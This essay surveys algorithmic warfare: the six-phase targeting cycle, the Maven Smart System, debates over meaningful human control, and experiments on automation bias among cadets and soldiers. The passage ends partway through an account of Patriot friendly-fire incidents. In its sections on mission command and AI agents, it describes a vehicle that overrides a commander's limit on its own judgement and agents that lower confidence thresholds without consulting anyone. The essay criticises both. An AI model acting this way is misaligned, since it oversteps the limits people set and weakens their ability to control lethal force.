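# Keeping human judgement, military advantage and political legitimacy in algorithmic warfare

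## What is algorithmic warfare, and where do people sit in it?

Algorithmic warfare means military operations in which software does much of the work of finding targets, ranking them, planning attacks or carrying them out. The US Defense Department used the phrase in 2017 to name its Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which set out to sort drone footage by machine (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates computer help for military staffs to the 1970s, when programmers wrote decision trees by hand. Developers now mostly let the software learn patterns from data. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armed forces want such software because they need to analyse the large amounts of information they collect and want to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against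 it.

Some of this software, known as decision-support systems, analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. Following one target from start to finish helps show where each system fits and what is left for people to do.

### One radar site, six phases

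In military usage, targeting is the whole process of choosing what to act against and how, including the shot, which is a small part of it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides this targeting cycle into six phases, and NATO's doctrine is nearly the same. The phases overlap, and staffs often go back a step. Suppose the target is a fixed early-warning radar on a hill, part of an enemy's air defences.

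1. The commander sets objectives. Political leaders hand down the aims of the campaign, and the joint force commander turns them into priorities and settles who may approve which targets. In this case the commander wants aircraft to cross the coast unseen. Software does little here. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, consider AI support at this level more an aspiration than a reality, though computer wargames may shape the goals indirectly.
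2. The staff develop the target. One program can flag the radar in satellite pictures, another can match the spot with radio emissions, and a third can rank it against other sites. Analysts work out what the radar contributes to the air-defence system as a whole, check the intelligence behind the identification, and confirm that an attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement. They also compare the site with the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack. If it passes, it goes forward for a prioritised target list.
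3. Planners choose a means. Software can suggest a weapon and estimate the damage to nearby buildings. Specialists decide how many of which weapon the job needs, or whether jamming the radar would do as well as bombing it.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces. Software can show which aircraft are free and in range. A military lawyer advises on the law, but the decision belongs to the commander.
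5. A unit plans and flies the mission. Software can plot the route, keep the target's position up to date and guide the missile. The crew can still break off if the site no longer matches its description.
6. Analysts assess the result. Software can compare pictures from before and after. People judge whether the radar still works and whether the strike hurt anyone it should not have, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

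The staff may have days or weeks for all this when the target is a radar that never moves, but not when it is a truck-mounted launcher that has just appeared. The Joint Chiefs call the second case dynamic targeting, and it usually happens within the current 24 hours. The same standards of diligence apply, but the doctrine accepts that the staff may know less about such a target before they attack it. Fast software is most useful in these cases, but they also give a person the least time to check it.

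The cycle also shows why it is a mistake to look for human control only at the final approval. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) interviewed or spoke with more than fifty military practitioners. She found that people exercise control throughout the process, and that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work. The commander in phase 4 sees a radar because other people, or their software, have already identified it as one. Ekelhof does not conclude that automation must erode control, since better awareness of the battlefield could increase it. But her argument shifts attention from the weapon to the earlier phases, where a machine's mistake is hard to distinguish from ordinary paperwork.

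International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies in all six phases, and three of its duties matter most. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. An air-defence radar qualifies as one, but a weather radar normally does not. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this judgement, so the test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information available at the time. Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as getting a fresh photograph of the hill, choosing a smaller bomb or waiting until the road below is empty.

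### Advice, attack and the loop

Militaries can use decision-support systems in nearly every phase, whereas autonomous weapons operate in phase 5. Blanchard and Bruun explain what this difference means for civilians. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it attacks the bus unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Designers and commanders can limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area and duration beforehand, and keep a way to call it off. Safe use of a decision-support system depends almost entirely on whether the user is able and willing to challenge its output. If the user approves every output, most of the difference between the two systems disappears.

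Whether a weapon is autonomous also depends on what it does, not on how it looks or how intelligent it is. A November 2026 Anews explainer on UN talks in Geneva points out that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator makes the decisions, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some classifications even include landmines. Autonomous weapons are alike in that the person who activates them may not know exactly what they will hit, or when and where. A UN expert group settled on a similar characterisation in September 2026.

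Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. In manual mode, the US Patriot air-defence missile system detects and tracks an incoming object, and the operator decides whether to engage. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, can pick out and fire at threats by itself under the crew's supervision, because there is no time to ask for approval in the last seconds of a missile's flight. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the particular attack or steps in once the weapon is on its way. Israel's Harpy, an old example, hunts for radar emissions and flies into their source, so it can attack a radar that nobody specifically selected.

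"Out of the loop" can mislead, because a person still decides when and where to launch the Harpy. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that human judgement over such weapons lies in that decision, and that many uses can be lawful if people keep making the critical decisions about when and how to employ them. The argument is strongest when the launching commander knows the area well and the weapon flies for a short time. It weakens as the commander knows less or the flight gets longer, because a weapon that homes on emissions cannot detect that the enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital.

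The same weapon system can fit more than one of the three positions. The Patriot, for example, also has an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target independently of the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that one system can be decision support one day and an autonomous weapon the next, depending on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the orders of the day.

### What the word "AI" hides

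Much of the public debate treats "AI in war" as one thing. Wood and colleagues object that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, and they would like the debate to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible. Four kinds of system matter most for targeting, and each fails in a different way.

Image recognition software labels objects in pictures. It is less accurate with fog, camouflage and anything unlike the pictures it learned from. Military Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that the US military's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Current software may well do better. Such software can also overestimate its own accuracy. In a 2021 US Air Force experiment, a program was right about 25 percent of the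 time but reported 90 percent confidence.

Data fusion combines many sources into one picture. It can work flawlessly and still mislead, because one stale record looks as reliable on screen as a fresh one. According to early findings, a stale record was the most likely cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Language models summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Their text can be wrong, and its fluency makes the errors harder to spot.

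Guidance software steers a weapon over the last stretch, sometimes because jamming has cut the link to its operator. Wood and colleagues think it raises narrower worries, mostly about reliability. Their example is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 image frames, or a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed. The frame count is a rough guide, as they partly concede, since engineers presumably chose the images with care. The right question about this missile is whether it will hit the vehicle it should, whereas with a ranked list of targets we should ask why a given target is on it.

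### The Maven Smart System

In practice the four kinds come bundled together. The main example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir Technologies builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 effort to have software scan drone video so that analysts did not have to watch it all day. It now displays satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and other feeds on a shared digital map.

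Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the system in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how a user marks an object on the screen with a few clicks, turning it into a "detection" that enters a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and helps find the best asset for the strike. The user picks a course of action and moves straight on to carrying it out. Stanley said commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this. One screen now covers most of phases 2 to 5 of the targeting cycle.

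A language model came in late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude joined the system. Commanders could then ask for target lists by type, radar stations for instance, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, Klare reports, it can go through the damage assessments and produce a new list within minutes. According to Military Times it also drafts a legal justification for each strike, which puts software close to the three duties of IHL. (Anthropic has since lost its place as a supplier in a dispute over limits on military use.)

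Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses Maven. These commands are the large headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. Palantir's chief technology officer has told Congress of "tens of thousands" of users, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian retelling of a Reuters story. The Pentagon's contract with the company was $480 million in 2024, and its ceiling rose to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September.

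Palantir says that its software does not decide on lethal force, and that people choose and approve the targets. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the same official distinguishes a platform that gives people a picture of the battlefield from one that commands forces, and warns that Maven could become the second kind. Maven currently nominates targets for people to review, and the official says it would be "a big deal" if it ran the targeting itself.

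### Three aims, and the arrangement that has to serve them

A country that fights with such systems has reason to want human judgement, military advantage and legitimacy at once. Judgement means that people should make real decisions about force, which is roughly what many states mean by "meaningful human control". Advantage means an edge over an enemy who jams and deceives. Legitimacy means that citizens, allies and courts accept that a use of force is lawful and properly authorised, and that someone can be held to account for it.

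Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Each minute of human review reduces that lead, and Wood and colleagues expect pressure to treat the person as a bottleneck. But review can also help militarily. An officer who notices that a supposed radar is an inflatable decoy saves a missile and keeps the real radar on the target list.

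Secrecy can protect military advantage while weakening political legitimacy. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about Maven on grounds of operational security, and some of those details would no doubt help an enemy. But secrecy also keeps the public from checking the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Legitimacy can also be a military asset, since allies who trust how a force picks its targets are more likely to share bases and intelligence with it.

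Human judgement usually helps political legitimacy, because a commander who actually made the decision can answer for the result. But a signature on every strike may reassure the public even if the signer had no time to read the file. And if the public insisted on a signature for every shot, the Phalanx would be unusable, because it has to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can approve each shot.

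How these tensions play out depends heavily on what surrounds the software. Suppose two headquarters run the same program and receive the same recommendation to strike the radar on the hill. In the first, an analyst must confirm the site from a source the software did not use, and has the authority to send the recommendation back. In the second, the recommendation is one of eighty that the officer on shift must clear by morning. Both have a human in the loop, but they differ in their architecture, which is the arrangement of software, people, procedures and rules that determines who decides what, when and on what information.

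## What makes human judgement over force meaningful?

Suppose the recommendation to strike the radar on the hill appears on an officer's screen. She sees a satellite picture with a box around the site, the label "air-defence radar", a confidence score and an estimate of the damage a strike would cause nearby. She presses "approve", and an aircraft takes off. A human was in the loop, but it isn't obvious that she exercised any judgement. Campaigners, philosophers, lawyers and military researchers have argued since 2013 about what is needed beyond a human's approval, and they would disagree about this officer.

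### The campaigners' phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The British government had just told Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, provided its software properly assessed the legal principles. The group concluded that a promise of "human control" alone meant very little, because a person sets the mission parameters for even a fully autonomous weapon.

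It therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon, and why this particular object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements rest on the view that, because proportionality has no formula, the legal rule depends on people who make a moral choice and could have chosen otherwise.

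The officer clearly meets the requirement of action, and her name in the log makes her at least formally accountable. She may not meet the requirement of information, because she can see from a label and a score what the software concluded, but not why. Control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction, as Article 36 (2015) said in a later briefing.

People soon began using the phrase "meaningful human control" without its definition. UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that many people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so they could mean control over weapon systems, certain critical functions, or attacks. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats,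 was concerned with weapons that would select and engage targets without such control. On that reading, the concept hardly applies to the officer at her screen, whose software only makes recommendations.

### How much must the officer know?

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, proposed a much stricter standard. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that soldiers have attacked without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A standard that hardly any attack in history meets can't show what is new about autonomy.

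Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can observe it only through sensors and computers, may have seconds to decide, and leaves the guidance to the missile. They still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the data with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether the shot is lawful. As an example of control that isn't meaningful, they describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on, with no idea of the context or the consequences.

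From such cases they derive three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared the operators, so that control is effective.

The officer is like the pilot if she has something besides the recommendation on which to base a refusal, and like the person with the light bulb if she doesn't. She has little influence over the third component. If nobody tested the software on weather radars, her control is defective however carefully she reads the screen.

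The officer doesn't have to know everything herself. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned fixed target relies on staff officers, lawyers and a commander, and Horowitz and Scharre hold those people responsible for their earlier decisions. This works as long as a person makes the decision at each step. If software found, checked and ranked the radar, the officer relies on work that no analyst can answer for, and in Horowitz and Scharre's account, only design, testing and training can make up for that.

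Some military lawyers doubt that the concept adds anything. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* points out that the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather information on the location, the target and the effects of the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre allow for this view. They describe two schools, one that treats meaningful control as a design principle that helps people obey existing law and another that treats it as a new legal requirement. US policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

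Villar's *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) distinguishes control, which means that a person can intervene in time, from judgement, which means assessing the facts against the rules of IHL. The officer has control, since she can always press "reject". Villar doubts that she exercises judgement, because the software selected the features to consider and presented her with a finished target. Villar's main example is a civilian who loses protection only while taking part in the fighting. Nobody can tell from a profile whether he is doing so at that moment. The argument is strong when the target is a person and weaker when it is a radar, whose nature changes little from hour to hour. It also assumes that the officer sees only the profile. Villar accepts systems that present information and leave the assessment to people, and a program could show both the profile and the evidence behind it.

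### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned to the philosophy of free will for a way to tell a real decision from an empty one, which none of the above provides. They borrowed John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who acts under the influence of a potent drug fails the first test, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the software as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn the two tests into necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

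Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. For the facts they use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "this site is an air-defence radar". The system tracks P if two things hold:

- If P were false, the system would not report P.
- If P were true, the system would report P.

These statements cover situations that did not occur, so one correct answer doesn't show that the system tracks anything. (They accept that software may work with probabilities, and leave the required reliability to be set for each purpose.) Their example is a program that sorted photos of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

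The same could happen with the radar. If most air-defence radars in the training pictures stood on fenced hilltops, the software may have learned to recognise fenced hilltops. A weather radar on a similar hill would then have received the same label, and the officer would have approved a strike on it too. Her approval would fail the tracking condition even if this site is an air-defence radar and the strike is lawful.

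The program can also fail to track the commander's reasons. The commander wanted the radar destroyed so that aircraft could cross the coast unseen. Once the aircraft have crossed, that reason no longer applies, and a program that keeps the site at the top of the list has stopped tracking it. But the condition applies to people and software together, so an officer who would have spotted the weather radar, or asked whether the strike still had a purpose, makes up for the program's fault. A good test of her click is whether she would have acted differently if the facts had been different.

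Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who properly understood the system and its moral significance. That person may be responsible because of an earlier choice. Drunk drivers, for example, answer for a crash because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Similarly, pilots locked into an automatic manoeuvre may be to blame for not checking the system before take-off, unless its designers made this impossible.

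Suppose now that the software tracks radars perfectly. The officer had one afternoon of training and doesn't know what the confidence score measures. Her commander accepted the system on the supplier's word, and the supplier's engineers never learned that one person would have to clear eighty targets in a night. None of them understood both the system and how it would be used well enough to answer for the strike, so the approval fails the tracing condition. The officer may still be blamed. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study mainly of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation assigns responsibility explicitly.

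Engineers and investigators can test whether a system meets the two conditions, but "adequate information" gives them nothing to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad cause. Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, so an autonomous weapon could in principle meet both, though the officer at her screen fails them. Anyone who thinks it wrong in itself to leave a killing to a machine will find the account too permissive.

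### Looking beyond the last click

Responsibility can lead back to planners and designers, which fits Ekelhof's finding that people exercise control throughout the targeting cycle. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, she asked whether directly handling a crewed weapon is enough to give its operator meaningful control. She goes further in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), complaining that nobody knows what "meaningful human control" means in practice and concluding from military practice that the phrase is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

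On this view, we can learn little from the officer's click until we know what came before it. Ten seconds at the screen may be enough if analysts spent a week studying the radar and a lawyer reviewed the file, but even an hour with the same picture may not be enough if software produced the file overnight.

But the argument doesn't establish how much control is enough. When many people share a task, each may also assume that another has checked. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, insist that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. They have a point when circumstances change, since a family may have moved in beside the radar after the file was compiled last week. Deciding late adds less for a remote site under constant observation.

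Defenders of meaningful human control reply that they always saw control as distributed, as Ekelhof does. According to an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the earliest version of the concept never required physical control over a weapon, and the concept includes the processes and doctrines by which people manage war. On that reading, much of the dispute is about terminology, although Article 36's insistence on human control over individual attacks remains a real difference.

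Ekelhof treats control as distributed among people, while Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, treats agency, the capacity to choose and act, as distributed between people and machines. Armed forces tend to divide the work into what humans do best and what machines do best, with the human in charge. Bode thinks this underestimates how much each changes the other. When a map only displays radar signals, the officer decides what deserves attention. When software gives her a ranked list, that choice has already been made, and she never considers sites left off the list. If the list also proposes a course of action, more of the choice moves to the software, even though her formal authority stays the same. Bode warns that the human in the loop may end up with only a nominal role.

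This is a good account of influence, and it draws attention to who prepared the data and designed the list. It helps less with assigning blame, because a court needs a person to hold responsible even if agency arises from the interaction between an officer and a program. The tracing condition is more useful for that purpose.

### From control to command

UN experts have already moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "control" altogether. They take it to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. In war, they argue, this wastes the machine's autonomy, slows decisions and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

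Hepworth and colleagues propose extending to machines what many Western armies call mission command. A commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Kate Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, modelling it on the advance directives patients use to set out their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base it on military doctrine instead, so that responsibility follows the existing chain of command.

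They illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, chooses one of three routes, and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news arrives partway through.

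In the radar example, this approach would have the officer exercise her judgement when writing the order instead of when clicking to approve a strike. She might tell a system to destroy the air-defence radars in one valley before dawn, to attack nothing within 500 metres of a house, and to report anything it can't identify. Writing such an order can take more thought than approving eighty recommendations. The approach works best where the limits are measurable and the area is well known.

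The evacuation also shows a weakness in Hepworth and colleagues' argument. The vehicle exceeded a limit based on its own assessment that the commander's purpose required it, and they count this as a success. If a weapon overrode the 500-metre limit in the same way, approval partway through would come too late for the people in the house. They accept that mutual trust, on which mission command rests, does not apply to machines, and offer a one-way "functional confidence" instead. Yet partly because of the evacuation story, they upgrade four other principles of mission command, including disciplined initiative, from partly applicable to applicable. They also say that researchers have not yet defined, let alone measured, what it means for a machine to understand an order. The idea they reject is also narrower than the one many of its defenders hold. Horowitz and Scharre, for example, accept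 missiles that nobody can recall after launch.

### When software takes the initiative

Hepworth and colleagues want a machine that can break a mission into parts and hand them to other machines. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this same ability causes people to lose influence over decisions. She focuses on AI agents, which combine a language model with tools and a memory so that they can plan, act, look at the result and try again. She acknowledges that public evidence doesn't show how far armed forces already use agents to fuse battlefield data, but a January 2026 US strategy calls for them in everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

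Older software requests human input at points its developers fixed beforehand, but an agent can decide when to request it. For example, if an agent has a record that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a certain vehicle, it may accept a lower confidence level for a similar vehicle, or send another drone to look, without consulting anyone. Even if its instructions specify when to call a human, a language model interprets them. The agent also translates the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change.

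Davidovic argues that human judgement should at least be part of the explanation of why a force struck one target and not another. Most of that explanation, she says, lies in how someone, or something, selected and interpreted the data. If an AI agent did this, the person who approves the result is reasoning about a selection that no human made. Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the police's omission explains the wrongful charge.

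The comparison fits the officer well if the file is all she has. But commanders have always relied on information that others selected, and human analysts can leave things out too. The difference is that when agents make the selection, there may be nobody who can explain why a weather report or a photograph was left out. The argument is weaker if the officer has an independent check, meaning a review based on evidence other than the data and software behind the recommendation. The prosecutor might have found the alibi if she had sent her own investigator. If the officer rejects ten of eighty targets on such evidence, her judgement is a large part of the reason those ten sites were not struck.

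Supervision is another possible answer, but Davidovic doubts that people can follow an agent's many small choices in real time. They would need other agents to monitor it, and would then be judging those agents' reports. She leaves open whether that could be enough.

### Can people judge in advance?

Critics of this argument can reply that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent and decide where to use it. Davidovic agrees that a human need not decide at every step, and notes that much of the policy debate already counts judgement exercised before deployment. But she argues that an agent that rewrites its plans and learns from its memory can produce an outcome so far from anyone's intention that neither the developer's purpose nor the commander's explains it. She admits that how far is too far remains one of the most important questions in the debate.

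The reply is convincing for the Phalanx gun. Its designers and crew can foresee the situation, a fast object coming straight at the ship, and the gun behaves at sea much as it did in trials. The reply is also fairly convincing for image recognition software that stays unchanged after testing and looks for one type of radar in one valley. It is much weaker for an agent that has accumulated six weeks of memories, because the agent has changed since the testers approved it. It may treat two sites differently even though they look identical to the officer, and she can't tell whether the difference comes from information she lacks or from a mistake.

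Some of this depends on choices people can still make. A force could clear the agent's memory between missions, or forbid it to lower its own confidence threshold. Davidovic recommends keeping some of the controlling instructions out of the language model's control. Such limits make advance judgement more reliable but remove some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive. Where people can't judge effectively, she would rather policymakers stopped treating human judgement as the main safeguard and put more effort into testing and technical limits. She considers a ban on agents in these roles unrealistic, and she doesn't ask for more signatures.

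How much human judgement can achieve in advance also depends on why we want it. If the aim is to avoid hitting weather stations, good testing may prevent more mistakes than a tired officer would. If the aim is to have someone answer for the strike, a particular person must have understood the system's likely errors and accepted them before it went into use. Some people think human dignity requires a person to decide about the particular people in the radar station, and no amount of testing would meet that requirement.

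## How well do people check what a machine recommends?

People can make two kinds of mistake when they check a machine's recommendation. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an officer may approve a strike on a weather radar because the software labelled it an air-defence radar, although the photograph in front of her suggests otherwise. The other is what psychologists call algorithm aversion, where she rejects a correct recommendation because it came from a machine. Lawyers and campaigners mostly worry about automation bias. Researchers have only recently begun to test military personnel, and the results don't all support that worry.

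### The aircraft experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the best-known experiment on a military task, tested only civilians. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a few features of an aircraft's shape to judge whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In each real round they gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer.

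The advice varied at random in three ways. It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong. That makes eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and had to keep their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched answers.

People with some background in AI relied on it more than people with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index. They estimate that people at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with some background and dropped to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which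 people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often, at more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with a perfect practice score.

Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do the task has a good reason to switch when told that a thoroughly tested algorithm gave a different answer. Participants could not have known that the advice was wrong about half the time, which is far worse than an armed force would knowingly accept. The top end of the curve is also probably based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The experiment is good evidence about who relies on AI more, but not about how often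 a trained analyst would miss an error.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured the harm from bad advice more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with simulated decisions to kill, a robot gave participants random advice, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percent. It is mildly reassuring that participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had identified someone as a civilian ally than when they had identified an enemy, so the robot's advice was less likely to change a decision to spare someone than a decision to kill.

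### Tests on people in uniform

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 study in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same aircraft task. Cadets are still training to become officers, so this study still didn't test serving officers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

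To isolate automation bias, the researchers took the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and looked only at those where the AI was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, they estimate that civilians switched to the AI's wrong answer 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. The cadets also rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested, switching nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to them.

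Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that military education and West Point's teaching on AI explain the gap, but other differences between the groups could also explain it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, when people had less experience of AI tools. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right during practice against the civilians' 52 percent, and a statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. The experiment covers only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which someone misses something, such as a clinic that isn't on the map, because the software never flagged it.

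The same paper reports algorithm aversion, or under-reliance, in 44 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45 percent of the civilians'. That would make it far more common than automation bias, but the figures are probably much too high. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so these rates would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include everyone who answered correctly the first time and so had no reason to switch.

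Better evidence of under-reliance comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system that the military uses for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that they approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

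This result is important because it comes from the right people and a realistic system. But a lower approval rate doesn't necessarily mean better checking. An officer who distrusts software will reject more of both its bad targets and its good ones, and approval rates don't distinguish between the two. More detail also made people readier to approve, which is good only if the detail gave them something to check. And people in an experiment don't have a long list of targets to clear by a deadline or a commander pressing them to hurry. This may partly explain why the finding fits so badly with press reports of hasty approvals in Gaza.

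Software may make little difference when people can see the target for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, some of which came with software that labelled the objects on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect. An officer reviewing a list of distant targets can't see them for herself.

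Expertise can make people rely too little on AI. In a 2023 study for the National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence community, people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. Yet experienced professionals were more accurate when they worked with AI whose recommendations were easier to explain. Tiredness causes a different problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a test in which people looked for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software didn't improve their results at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, they detected threats no worse with its help, but they felt more confident about their false alarms.

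Senior officers say they trust AI more when it shares control with people. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in an imaginary war. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), their trust averaged 0.68 for AI that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous AI. It fell to 0.47 in scenarios with the highest civilian casualties. These results suggest that officers do not trust AI uncritically, but the survey measured only what they said, and they may behave differently in a real war, especially when tired.

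### Two accidents with air-defence systems

Both kinds of failure have occurred in real cases involving much older software. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

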